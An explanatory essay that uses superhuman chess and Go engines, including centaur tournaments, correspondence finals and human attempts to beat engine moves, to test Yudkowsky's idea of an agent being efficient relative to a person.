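# Superhuman chess and Go engines as tests of relative efficiency

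## What it means for an engine to be efficient relative to a person

Chess and Go engines are programs that choose moves by combining a search through possible continuations with an evaluation, a numerical estimate of who stands better. Chess engines caught up with the best human players in the 1990s, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Go engines took longer. AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. In ordinary play, the best engines for both games are now far stronger than any person. But a program that wins nearly every game may still have a weakness that an opponent can name beforehand and exploit.

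Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, proposed calling an agent efficient, relative to you and within a domain, if it "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance". The definition appears in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on Arbital, an explanatory site he helped found. He had in mind systems much more capable and general than game programs. But efficiency is easier to check in board games than almost anywhere else, because they have fixed rules, an agreed goal and huge archives of play, and anyone can look up an engine's evaluation of any position.

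### The definitions, in words and in symbols

Yudkowsky defines efficiency separately for estimates and choices. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict the direction in which its estimates are wrong. It is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of.

His example for estimates is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. Even a vastly superior intelligence could not give the exact number, but nobody should expect its estimate to be 10% too high, because it could follow the same reasoning that led a person to expect the error and correct for it. He argues that the closest existing parallel is the price of a heavily traded share. Such prices are sometimes badly wrong and fall sharply, but hardly anyone can reliably predict the falls a month ahead.

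To put this in symbols, let *v* be the engine's estimate of a position, *V* the value that it is an estimate of, and *I* everything the observer knows before the outcome. Epistemic efficiency then means

E[ *V* − *v* | *I* ] = 0

An engine is efficient relative to a person if its expected error is zero given what that person knows. Individual errors can be large, as long as the person's knowledge doesn't help predict their direction. A player's belief that the engine overrates knights, for example, counts against the engine only if results bear it out. In a fair test, the player writes down a correction before seeing the results, and we then check whether the corrected numbers are closer to those results than the engine's were. Suppose a player picks a type of position in advance, and across two hundred examples the engine gives White an expected score of 70% but White scores 50%. The engine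 has then failed the test for that player and that type of position, however accurate it is elsewhere.

For choices, let *U* be the result by the engine's own goal (in chess, one point for a win, half for a draw, nothing for a loss), and let *S* be the set of strategies that the observer can devise and carry out. Instrumental efficiency means

E[ *U*(engine's strategy) ] ≥ E[ *U*(*s*) ] for every *s* in *S*

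*S* contains only strategies that the observer can carry out, so it excludes "play the best move every time", which nobody can follow. Which strategies it includes depends on the observer's resources. A grandmaster has more strategies available with three hours than with three minutes, and a human–engine team (a person who consults an engine and makes the final choice of move) has still more. The same program can therefore pass against one of these observers and fail against another.

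*U* is the engine's goal, not the spectator's. A Go program trained only to win, by any margin, will often give away points when it is far ahead because doing so is safer. A human who would have won by more has not found a better strategy by the program's standard.

An engine can have one kind of efficiency without the other. A fortress is a defensive set-up that cannot be broken although the defender has less material. Engines have often scored such positions as nearly winning for the side with the extra piece. When a strong player recognises the fortress and knows that the score is too high, the engine has failed epistemically. If every legal move now leads to a draw, the wrong score does not affect the result. The engine loses half a point through this error only if it steered into the fortress some moves earlier, when another line would have won. More generally, an error that shifts the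 scores of all the candidate moves by the same amount does not change the engine's choice.

### Perfection, strength and the absence of errors

An engine can be efficient relative to a person without playing perfectly, as long as that person can't find better moves unaided. A tic-tac-toe program can be perfect, since a computer can work through the whole game. In chess, exact results exist only for positions with a handful of pieces left, and nobody can certify that an engine plays the rest perfectly. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate relative efficiency with Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player, in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online companion to their book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsen is instrumentally efficient relative to most people who play chess, but not relative to Stockfish, the best-known of the top chess engines. An ordinary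 player who watches Carlsen lose to Stockfish can infer that Carlsen went wrong somewhere, but could not, unaided, have shown him the better move.

High average strength isn't enough for efficiency either. Someone moderately better than you at chess will beat you most of the time but still make blunders that you correctly recognize. If Anyone Builds It describes the sign of a large enough gap as doubting your own analysis, rather than the move, when your opponent plays something that looks bad. People do treat engines this way, but this sign reflects the observer's confidence in the engine, which can be too high or too low. For example, a player who has learned to defer to the engine may also defer on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

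An efficient agent can still make errors. The definition rules out only errors that the observer can predict *systematically* and *in advance*, so lucky guesses and hindsight don't count. Engines do make real errors. *Diary STC rating list* (Schröder, 2026) reports the results of 27,000 games between a January 2026 build of Stockfish and other engines. Stockfish won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358, or about 5%. Each loss contains at least one real mistake by Stockfish, unless the starting position was already lost. Testers often start engine games from lopsided openings to avoid endless draws, so there may be considerably fewer real mistakes than losses. Efficiency relative to a person depends less on the number of mistakes than on whether that person could have predicted where they would occur.

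### What Yudkowsky claimed about chess programs

The Arbital article is undated but most likely comes from the mid-2010s. Other material on the site dates from then, such as a comment by the AI researcher Paul Christiano from 28 December 2015 (Christiano (2015)). If so, the "modern chess program" the article refers to is an engine from before neural networks transformed computer chess.

Yudkowsky writes that instrumentally efficient agents are unknown outside very limited domains. Chess programs are far stronger than any human, but in his view they had not reached the point where every move that looks like a mistake must be "secretly clever". People do not dismiss out of hand the idea that a human has found a better move than the program, though they do dismiss an uncle who claims to have a secret for predicting share prices.

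He then narrows the claim to say that an ordinary person, as opposed to an international grandmaster with hours to think, should regard the program as instrumentally efficient. It will not make "any mistake that you can understand as a mistake". If it plays something unexpected, such a person should conclude either that the move is exceptionally good or that the move they had expected was surprisingly bad. They can explain its choices only by saying that each move had the greatest probability of winning. He therefore asserts that the program is efficient relative to ordinary players, but leaves open whether it is efficient relative to grandmasters with time to think. The later sections test both claims with stronger engines and better-equipped people than those he was writing about.

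An essay on AlphaGo published by the Future of Life Institute extends the argument to Go. It likens the belief that you can spot AlphaGo's mistakes to the belief that you can see exploitable patterns in share prices with the naked eye. The essay treats the case against such beliefs as a very strong presumption, not a proof, but one meant to outweigh arguments that look reasonable on the surface. It also notes that people used to describe early chess programs in psychological terms, saying that one did not understand the centre or that another moved its queen too much. Such descriptions stopped working as the programs improved. Each description is in effect a prediction of error. If a program does move its queen too much, an opponent who has noticed knows what sort of mistake to wait for, and the program is inefficient relative to that opponent.

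Yudkowsky expects a general agent to be efficient relative to humans because it can use any line of thought that a human can. This requires the agent to be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any human's and to search at least as wide a space of strategies. A game engine isn't guaranteed to meet either condition. For example, nobody can explain to Stockfish in the middle of a game that the position is a fortress. One commenter on the Arbital article nevertheless treats efficiency at chess as a precondition for playing superhuman chess, which would make strength sufficient evidence of efficiency. The definitions don't support this, because an engine could be superhuman on average and still be predictably wrong in positions that opponents seldom reach. Whether such positions exist is an empirical question, and where to look for them depends on how the programs work.

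### How engines choose their moves

Stockfish searches a tree. From the current position it tries moves, replies and replies to the replies, down to some depth, and applies its evaluation to the positions at the ends of the branches. It then works backwards. Each side picks the move that is best for itself, so the value of a position *p*, for the player to move, is

value(*p*) = max over moves *m* of [ −value(*p* after *m*) ]

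where the minus sign appears because the turn passes to the opponent. Most of the tree is not worth the time. If one move already secures an evaluation of +0.3, and the first reply to another move brings the score down to −1, the program can drop that other move at once, since further replies can only make it worse. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning, and it never changes the answer. Stockfish also takes shortcuts that can change it, chiefly by searching unpromising moves to a smaller depth, and a strong quiet move can occasionally slip through.

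For most of computer chess history, programmers wrote the evaluation by hand as a formula that assigned values to features such as a bishop or a safe king. In version 12, released in 2020, the Stockfish developers introduced a small neural network of a type first used in shogi. It runs quickly on an ordinary processor because most of its calculation carries over from one position to the next. Against its predecessor, the new version won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost (a game pair is two games from the same opening with colours reversed). The developers removed the handwritten formula entirely in Stockfish 16.1. In version 18 they refined correction history, a technique that adjusts the network's evaluations during the search, and the release notes report better judgement of fortresses and stalemates. In effect, the programmers themselves removed a directional error of the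 kind the epistemic test is meant to detect.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, works differently. Its descendants include the open-source programs Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, for chess and KataGo for Go. A single large neural network takes in a position and produces two outputs: a probability for each legal move, which serves as a hint about where to look, and an estimate of the likely result. The search then grows a tree one step at a time. At each position along the way it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

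*Q*(*a*) + *c* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached after move *a*, *P*(*a*) is the probability the network gives the move, *n*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries for all moves in the position, and *c* is a constant. The left-hand term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The right-hand term favours moves that the network rates as plausible but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as a move is tried more often. The program usually plays the move it has tried most. This method is called Monte Carlo tree search. Each step of the search is called a visit, so the number of visits per move played measures how much computation the program uses. If a good move has a very low *P*, the search may need a great many visits before it explores it in depth.

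The network starts with random settings and learns from self-play, in which it plays games against itself with the help of the search. Training then shifts its move probabilities towards the moves the search preferred, and its estimates of the result towards the actual results. The improved network plays the next batch of games. After training, the network normally stays fixed, and more visits can make up for its misjudgements only as far as the search reaches. It has also learned only from the kinds of position that came up in its training games, so training would do little to reveal that it misreads a type of position that programs of its kind hardly ever play into.

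The two families of chess engine are not entirely separate. Stockfish 19's developers trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. Agreement between Stockfish and Leela about a position is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent engines would be.

### How strong they are, and what a rating measures

Chess players and engine testers express strength in Elo ratings, a system named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has rating *R*A and player B has *R*B, the expected score of A, with draws counted as half, is

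*E*A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*B − *R*A)/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. A lead of 800 points makes the exponent −2, so the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 99%. The weaker player's expected score is then about one point in a hundred games, perhaps from two draws.

Carlsen was rated 2823 in July 2026, when he completed fifteen unbroken years as number one, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were next at 2792, according to Sportal.bg's *Магнус Карлсен е номер 1 вече 15 години* (2026). He still led in November (ChessBase, *FIDE ratings*, 2026). CCRL (2026), a group of volunteers who play programs against one another, rated Stockfish 17.1 on eight processors at 3792 in its May blitz list, which is based on nearly two million games. The formula would convert the 969-point gap into a score of 99.6% for the engine.

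That subtraction is only a rough guide, because Carlsen earned his rating against people and Stockfish earned its rating against programs. Elo measures differences within a pool of players, not the level of the pool as a whole. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), Stockfish 18 is rated 4093 in Fischer random chess, where the pieces on the back rank start in shuffled order, and 3829 in another shuffled variant called Chess324. The difference does not mean that the program plays 264 points worse in Chess324. An older estimate by the Stockfish developers compares the engine with people without combining two rating pools. They estimated that version 11, on a four-core computer, could play level with the human champion while using a thousandth of his thinking time. As far as the estimate shows, nobody played that match, but the engine has improved several times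 over since then.

NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) records the release of the latest version, Stockfish 19, on 5 September 2026. In the developers' tests it gained up to 44 points on version 18, which corresponds to a score of about 56% against it. Stockfish also has close rivals. In the Fischer random list, an engine called Reckless was eight points ahead of Stockfish 18, a lead within the margin of error, and Leela was only 13 points behind Stockfish.

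The formula predicts results between engines fairly well, though not always. Banks lists a program called Stash whose opponents were rated 391.6 points higher on average. The formula predicts a score of 9.5%, and Stash scored 9.3% over 680 games. Tcheran, another program, faced opponents rated 143 points higher in Chess324. The formula predicts about 30%, but Tcheran scored 21.5% over 300 games. Part of such a discrepancy may come from the rating software, which does not necessarily follow the textbook curve exactly.

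The formula itself makes a deeper assumption, that a single number can describe a player's strength. Suppose A scores 90% against B, and B scores 90% against C. Each result corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Elo multiplies these odds, so it predicts odds of 81 to 1 for A over C, a score of almost 99%. If C instead scores 90% against A, no three ratings can fit all the results. Elo would give all three players the same rating and predict an even score in every pairing. In chess, such loops have mostly been small enough to ignore. In Go, the assumption failed when amateurs learned a simple method that beats programs far stronger than any professional.

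## Human–engine teams and the loss of their advantage

A person who consults an engine can always play its first choice. This makes a human–engine team, which players also call a centaur, a very demanding observer to set against a chess engine. In the notation used earlier, the strategies *S* open to the team include "copy the engine every time", so the team's best strategy cannot score less than the engine's own:

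max over *s* in *S* of E[ *U*(*s*) ] ≥ E[ *U*(engine's strategy) ]

If the team and the engine alone perform equally well, the engine is instrumentally efficient relative to that team. If the team performs better, its human members can sometimes tell that a different move is better, often enough to affect the results. One good game would not establish this, but a lead that lasted for hundreds of games would.

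The comparison is fair only if the team and the lone engine have the same program, hardware and time. A team with three computers and four engines may beat one engine on one computer because of the extra machinery, without the person adding anything. Even copying an engine's moves takes time when the clock is running. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who directed the tournament described in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel 2014), lists there the ways a team can fall behind. An engine on its own calculates throughout its opponent's turn and can reply at once if the expected move comes. A person has to read the screen, compare lines and enter the move, and sometimes interrupts an analysis that was about to find something important.

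People also make clerical mistakes. Ozymandia, a participant in the same event, reviewed its games in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* and found several that were decided by a mistaken input. One player, short of time, resigned a slightly worse position because he wrongly believed he had blundered. A real team can therefore score below its own engine, even though a team playing its best strategy cannot. Such a team may still include someone who knows better moves than the engine's.

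### From León to the Ultimate Challenge

Kasparov launched this form of play as "advanced chess" in León, Spain, in June 1998, a year after he lost to Deep Blue. He and Veselin Topalov each had an hour per game, a database and the engine Fritz 5, and they tied their six-game match 3–3. Viswanathan Anand won the León event in each of the next three years and lost to Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. Because both players had the same software, the León matches compared grandmasters with one another, not a team with an engine.

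The PAL/CSS freestyle tournaments, eight events played online between 2005 and 2008, came closer. Entrants could play alone, in groups, with any number of computers, or leave an engine to play by itself. The first event ended in a famous upset, which ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that day. ZackS turned out to be two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, rated 1685 and 1398 by the US federation. They used three ordinary computers and four engines: Fritz, Shredder, Junior and Chess Tiger. In the final they won 2.5 to 1.5 against the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had engines of his own and a colleague rated above 2600. Some spectators suspected that Kasparov was helping ZackS, which he denied.

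Some of their opponents were about 1,000 rating points stronger. Without computers, the Elo formula would give the amateurs about one point in 300 games against such players. So the engines supplied most of the teams' playing strength, and skill in using them mattered more than skill at chess. A four-game final is a tiny sample, but later research also suggests this. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) cites a study by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch that found no correspondence between people's results in ordinary tournaments and their results in freestyle events.

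According to Shoresh and Loewenstein, a team consistently took first place. Asked of those years, the question of whether teams beat engines that played alone gets a "yes, but..." from Nickel. Teams did better in all-play-all events, where they knew their opponents in advance and could prepare, than in open events with late pairings, and unaided engines drew many games, particularly with White. The order was already shifting by the sixth event. Nickel reports in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that the engine Rybka, running on 32 processors with nobody choosing its moves, came first in the qualifying stage. Rybka's programmer, Vasik Rajlich, won the final.

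Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and international master, compared the quality of the moves instead of the results. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used Stockfish 4, an engine from 2013, to analyse 850 performances by freestyle entrants and 849 by engines in computer events of the same years. If the two groups played equally well, each would take about half of the top hundred places. Freestyle entrants took 85 of those places when Regan ranked the performances by how often they matched Stockfish's first choice, but slightly fewer than half when he ranked them by average error per move.

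Average error is more relevant to efficiency than the rate of matching Stockfish's first choice, since a different move can be just as good. The matching rate also depends on the kind of position. Team games offer fewer reasonable moves per position than engine games do, so the best move is easier to find. But the engines with the smallest errors had the advantage of slower games, so neither measure shows whether teams or engines were better under equal conditions.

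The 2014 Freestyle Battle, held on the InfinityChess server, allows a more direct comparison of teams with unaided engines. Thirty entrants played one another once, with 90 minutes each plus 15 seconds a move. Before each round, they chose whether to play as a team or let an engine play unaided. After 18 of the 29 rounds, Nickel counted 96 games between teams and unaided engines. The teams had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13, a score of 55.7%, equivalent to a lead of 40 Elo points.

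Part of that lead came from the pairings, because the teams had White in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black. Weighting the colours equally reduces their score to 54.4%, a lead of 31 points. Chance alone would give one side or the other a lead at least that large about one time in eight. The hardware mattered too. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran a private engine called Cryptic on machines with 16 or 20 processor cores. The teams scored exactly 50% in their 30 games against it, compared with 58% against all the other engines. The "pure" engines also had some human help, because their operators supplied prepared openings.

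Intagrand won the Freestyle Battle 2014 with 20.5 points out of 29, and Maximus came second with 19.5 (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). Intagrand was a team of four that included a specialist in opening databases. Alvin Alcala played alone as Maximus against teams with far more hardware, according to Ang's *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (2014).

Three years later, in the Ultimate Challenge that InfinityChess held from 21 April to 20 May 2017, the engine Zor came first and the best team, playing as Thomas A. Anderson, came third. The economist Tyler Cowen had written in 2013 that it was getting hard to see any major advantage for teams over engines alone, and that any remaining advantage was unlikely to last. Kasparov disagreed. In a conversation with Cowen published on 10 May 2017, during the tournament, he said he was confident that a team with the right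 operator could outperform the best computers. One tournament does not refute him, because Zor may have had better hardware and the teams may have lacked the right operator. But confirming his claim would take a team that outperformed the best engines, and the trend since 2005 had been against teams.

In December 2017, after DeepMind presented AlphaZero, Marginal Revolution, the blog that Cowen co-writes, declared that human–engine teams, or centaurs, had lost their advantage (*The Age of the Centaur is Over*, 2017). But AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish alone, not a team using Stockfish, so its victory was indirect evidence at best. The essayist gwern estimates that the centaur era in chess lasted barely a decade and would have been shorter if computer chess had attracted serious research after Deep Blue. He estimates that it lasted a year at most in Go.

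### What people added, and how programs took it over

The teams' wins in 2014 came mostly from the opening. They won 24 games against engines, 20 of them with White, and Nickel concluded that they had almost no advantage when they gained nothing from the opening. A team could also study an opponent's engine beforehand and steer towards positions the engine was said to misjudge. Where that worked, the engine was inefficient relative to the team.

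People also decided what the engines should analyse and for how long. Nickel describes a game between two teams in which Black had a winning queen check on move 34. Several engines scored the resulting position as about equal, and the man playing Black trusted them and settled for an equal endgame. In later tests Houdini 4, one of the leading engines of the time, took 80 minutes to show even a minimal preference for the check, and Stockfish took three minutes. When the tester entered the check and the obvious moves that followed, Stockfish took only about half a minute to find the rook sacrifice that made it work. A person could thus expose the engines' error by entering the first few moves of the right line.

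When engines disagreed, somebody had to choose between them. Nickel treats this as one human task among several, alongside managing the clock and applying knowledge of pawn structures. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* treats it as the main one, saying that the person usually picked which program to follow in a given position and seldom added chess judgement. On that account, much of the "human" advantage in 2005 came from having several engines with different weaknesses. The post then describes a program that makes the choice itself. Tom Zahavy and his colleagues combined up to ten versions of AlphaZero, each trained towards a different strategy. The combination played better than AlphaZero alone and did better on a set of puzzles that defeat ordinary engines.

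Players now rely on machines for preparation as well. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, describes the tools in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). Players can look up a neural-network evaluation for almost any opening move in an online database, search millions of games for similar pawn structures, and consult exact results for every endgame with up to seven pieces. Edwards used to win by out-researching his opponents. He now thinks people's main hope is slow manoeuvring in fixed pawn structures, where a plan may take dozens of moves to work.

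### A team made of two programs

Results in freestyle tournaments depended on human skill, hardware, preparation and luck. Shoresh and Loewenstein isolated one factor, the ability to tell which partner to trust in a given position. In place of a human they used Maia, a network trained only on human games to predict the move a person would play. Their version plays at a rating of about 1900, the level of a strong club player. Its partner was a Leela network trained only by self-play. Neither network used search. The team played any move the two agreed on, and a "manager" chose between their moves when they disagreed.

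In the first experiment, the partners were about equally strong and played against Stockfish 11 at the shallowest search depth. Each arrangement played 1,000 games, taking both colours in each of 500 opening positions.

| Player or manager | Score against Stockfish |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35.2% |
| Maia alone | 40.0% |
| Team, Stockfish 14 as manager, depth 1 | 47.8% |
| Team, Stockfish 14 as manager, best result at any depth | 50.1% |
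| Team, trained manager | 54.4% |
| Team, approximate oracle | 79.9% |

A team that chose at random between its two partners' moves had a score between theirs. The much stronger Stockfish 14 did better as a manager, but deeper search barely improved its choices. At depth 15, it would have scored 94% against this opponent if it had played its own moves. As a manager, it evaluated each suggested move as though it would play the rest of the game itself, but Maia and Leela had to play those moves. It could therefore choose a line that only a much better player could handle.

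The trained manager learned from game results which partner to prefer in which position. It never saw the moves its partners suggested, and Shoresh and Loewenstein found no sign that it had learned to guess them. It still beat the expert, because it had learned about its two partners. This fits the ZackS result that amateurs who knew their engines' habits could outdo grandmasters with more chess knowledge.

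The oracle played out both suggestions against the actual opponent and picked the one that ended better, using information no real observer has. Its 80% result shows that one of the partners had often suggested a better move than the one a manager chose. A failure of efficiency would also require that someone could have predicted which move was better, and the result does not show that.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia unchanged and paired it with three successively stronger Leela networks, strengthening the opponent each time so that Leela alone scored close to half. Both the trained manager and Stockfish improved on Leela alone with the first network, but neither did with the two stronger ones. The oracle still found large gains, so Maia could still improve the team's play, but in a small number of decisive positions that the managers couldn't identify.

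They also looked for a rule that a person could follow. Experiments with the engines of the early 1980s had found that people were better at positional play, especially with pawn structures, and machines were better at tactics. In the new experiment, no single feature of the position, such as the number of pieces or the safety of the king, explained much about when the trained manager preferred Maia. A weighted sum of such features always chose the same partner and gained nothing, but a deep network that combined them in more complicated ways did bring a gain. The old advice about when to overrule the machine therefore no longer worked, even for partners of equal strength. However, Maia models people playing without a computer's help, while people on a real team can query their engine repeatedly. Leela without search is also far weaker than the program people use. The experiment explains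 how a team's advantage can fade as the gap in strength between its partners grows, but it cannot show when this happened to human teams.

### The correspondence finals

The longest series of results comes from correspondence chess. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines and gives players 50 days for every ten moves, which is ample time to try to improve on the engine's choices. CCLA, the American correspondence league, has published result counts for the first 32 world finals. In the first final, which began in 1950, 63 of 85 recorded games (74%) had a winner, compared with 46% in the 16th, which began in 1999.

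The table continues from the 25th final, with percentages worked out from the counts. (CCLA's own percentages are not always right: it gives 90.9% draws for the 31st final, but 121 out of 136 is 89.0%.)

| Final | Years | Games | White wins | Draws | Black wins | Decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 120 | 22 | 90 | 8 | 30 (25.0%) |
| 26th | 2010–2015 | 136 | 20 | 112 | 4 | 24 (17.6%) |
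| 27th | 2011–2014 | 136 | 13 | 120 | 3 | 16 (11.8%) |
| 28th | 2013–2017 | 136 | 17 | 116 | 3 | 20 (14.7%) |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 136 | 8 | 123 | 5 | 13 (9.6%) |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 6 | 127 | 3 | 9 (6.6%) |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 136 | 12 | 121 | 3 | 15 (11.0%) |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 7 | 119 | 10 | 17 (12.5%) |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | – | 126 | – | 10 (7.4%), apparently all awarded |

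The slight recovery in the 32nd final is misleading. Steffen Bock lost 13 of his 16 games, and only four of the other 123 games in the final were decisive. A member of the US Chess Federation's forum, in the thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, checked a couple of Bock's losses with Stockfish and found the final positions even. Bock had probably stopped playing for reasons unrelated to his positions. Edwards took the title with two more wins than losses, and he attributes one of those wins to an opponent's clerical error. Hans Berliner won the fifth final, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses.

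Ten players shared first place in the 33rd final because an opponent had died. Uski (2023) reported on a computer-chess forum, in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, that the players had completed 55 games by late November 2023 and drawn them all. A month later he noticed nine wins and assumed that somebody had quit. Another member replied that Aleksandr Dronov, three times world champion, had died on 7 December.

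The 17 players had 136 games between them, 120 of which were among the 16 survivors. A post in *ELO rating*, a thread on the chess site Lichess, lists 126 draws and no decisive games, evidently leaving out awarded points. If the survivors drew all 120 of their games and Dronov had already drawn six, the ICCF would have awarded his opponents wins in his ten unfinished games. This is a reconstruction, but it also explains why there were ten champions. They were the players who had not finished their games with Dronov, and the six who had already drawn with him ended half a point behind.

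The same contributor found 136 draws and one decisive game in the 2024 Candidates, the stage before the final. The loser of that game had played a move outside the engine's top five suggestions. The first 13 games to finish in the 34th final were also draws. By November 2025, draws made up around 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments, according to *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025).

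### What the draws can and cannot measure

It is tempting to conclude that people no longer add anything. The draws do show that one engine-assisted player rarely gains enough on another to win. But both sides have engines, and both sides have people. Suppose a skilled person adds *h* rating points to an engine rated *R*. When two such teams meet, the difference between them is

(*R* + *h*) − (*R* + *h*) = 0

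whether *h* is nothing or a hundred. The finals compare one person's contribution with another's, and a contribution that all the finalists share cancels out.

Chess also has a wide drawing margin, so a small mistake or a small advantage may not change the result. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes a near-universal belief that the starting position is a draw. Strong engines playing each other without human help also draw most of their games from ordinary openings. Regan's *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) reports that White won 11 of the 64 games in that year's main engine final and the other 53 were drawn.

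Draws also limit how large a difference the results can show. If 98% of games end in draws, a player who won all the rest would score 51%, a lead of only 7 Elo points. A person might regularly find slightly better moves than the engine and still draw almost every game. If these better moves never change a result, they do not count against the engine's instrumental efficiency, but they might matter against a weaker opponent or from a harder starting position.

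One remedy is to score draws more finely. In November 2025 Nickel announced a 13-player correspondence tournament to test a system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. A win scores 5 points to 0, a draw in which one side finishes with more material scores 3 to 1, and a draw with equal material scores 2 to 2. This should separate players who would otherwise tie. But it changes the goal, so a person who scored better under Rutar's rules would not have shown that the engine erred at ordinary chess.

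Engine testers have a better solution, which is to play pairs of games from lopsided openings. *ELO rating* says they choose openings in which White is already close to winning, so that small differences in skill decide whether White wins. If one player wins with White and then draws with Black, the difference comes from the play rather than the opening.

A clean test of the human contribution would use such openings and match a team against the engine it consults, with identical hardware and the same time for each move. It would need a second group of operators who always enter the engine's first choice, to measure how much handling the computer worsens the results. If the team had several engines, a third group would let a program choose among the same engines, to separate the person's contribution from the benefit of having more than one engine. The organisers would fix the number of games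 beforehand and log every override.

If half the games had a winner, the team's true score was 52%, and the games counted as independent, it would take about 1,250 games for the team's edge to equal two standard errors. Counting the paired games together would reduce that number, but at correspondence speed the test would still take years. A contributor to the Lichess thread suggested an easier experiment, though he said he didn't know anyone who would bother to run it: enter ICCF events, give Stockfish three minutes for each move, play whatever it chooses, and see whether every game ends in a draw.

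## Human attempts to improve on engine moves

In a human–engine team, the person's own judgement of moves shows up only in overrides, when they decide to play something other than the engine's top-ranked move.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose that a correct override gains *a* points on average, compared with playing the engine's move, and that a wrong one costs *b*. If the person is right with probability *p*, each override changes the expected score by

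*p* · *a* − (1 − *p*) · *b*

This is positive only when

*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose a hypothetical player gains 0.10 points from each correct override of the engine and loses 0.03 from each wrong one. To break even, the player must be right in 0.03/0.13, or about 23%, of overrides. If the player overrides the engine 100 times and is right 8 times, the 8 better moves gain 0.80 points and the other 92 lose 2.76, so the player scores about 2 points less than by copying the engine every time.

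Now suppose the player learns to recognise the positions in which the good ideas tend to come, and so overrides only 20 times while keeping six of the eight good moves. Those six gain 0.60 points and the other 14 lose 0.42, for a net gain of 0.18. The ideas are no better than before, but the player now knows when to trust them. The definition of efficiency likewise counts only errors that the observer can predict systematically. A collection of brilliant human moves therefore proves little unless we also know how many other ideas failed.

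A correspondence player can avoid many of the failures by testing an idea on the engine before playing it. If the engine refutes the idea, the player loses hours of computer time but no points. Overriding the engine can also do almost no harm when it gives several moves the same evaluation. If the moves are in fact equally good, *b* is zero and the person can choose among them according to any plan.

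### Playing beyond the search horizon

Early anti-computer play exploited the search horizon, the limit of how far ahead a program looks. If an attack takes twenty moves and the program looks ten moves ahead, the program will react in time only if its evaluation detects an early sign of danger. A player who knows which signs the evaluation misses can predict the program's errors and wait for them.

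Vladimir Kramnik played eight games against the program Deep Fritz in Bahrain in October 2002, when he was world champion. He won the second and third games by playing conservatively for long-term advantages that lay outside the program's search. The conditions helped him. The programmers had frozen the code beforehand and Kramnik had practised against a copy for several months, so he could look for weaknesses in advance and count on finding them again in the match. He could also adjourn any game that went beyond 56 moves and analyse it overnight with the copy.

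Kramnik then lost the fifth game through a blunder. In the sixth he sacrificed a piece for an attack, although defending against such attacks was what programs did best. Fritz defended accurately, and Kramnik resigned in a position that later analysis suggests he could have held. He had found a kind of position in which his judgement was better than the program's, but he did not keep to it. The match ended 4–4.

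This way of playing soon stopped working. Kramnik lost a 2006 match to a later version of Deep Fritz, overlooking a checkmate in one move. David Smerdon's *Man vs Machine in the Time of COVID* calls it the last match between a human and a computer on even terms. In 2008, Hikaru Nakamura won a well-known blitz game against Rybka, then the leading engine, by keeping the position closed and exploiting the program's tendency to play for a win whatever the risk. According to Chess.com's *Komodo Beats Nakamura In Final Battle*, programmers had removed most of the easily exploitable weaknesses by the time Komodo became the top engine in 2015.

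### A rook move in a Sicilian

Correspondence players kept finding such weaknesses for some years longer. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, the correspondence champion Jon Edwards gives an example from his game with Carlos Cruzado Duenas. After Black's 20th move, each side had a queen, two rooks, a bishop and six pawns. White's bishop moved on the light squares and Black's on the dark.

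A 2014 opening book gave only one continuation for White, castling on move 21. White then wins a pawn and reaches an ending with queens and bishops. Engines of the time rated this line best because of the extra pawn. But Black can set up a blockade on the dark squares, which White's bishop cannot attack, and Edwards judged the ending a draw.

Edwards played 21.Rb5 instead, offering to exchange a pair of rooks. When Black took the rook, White recaptured with a pawn, putting it on the b-file, where no black pawn could stop it. White's queen then captured Black's a-pawn, and Black's queen captured White's other b-pawn. Material was level, so by a simple count White had done worse than in the engines' line. On move 31 Black exchanged queens, leaving each side with a rook, a bishop and five pawns.

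With the queens gone, White's king could safely cross the board. It went to the queenside, came back through the centre, walked round behind Black's remaining kingside pawns and captured one on move 66. Black resigned after White's 77th move, 56 moves after the rook offer. Edwards writes that the correct evaluation was well beyond the engines' horizon, but not beyond that of "a hard-working human".

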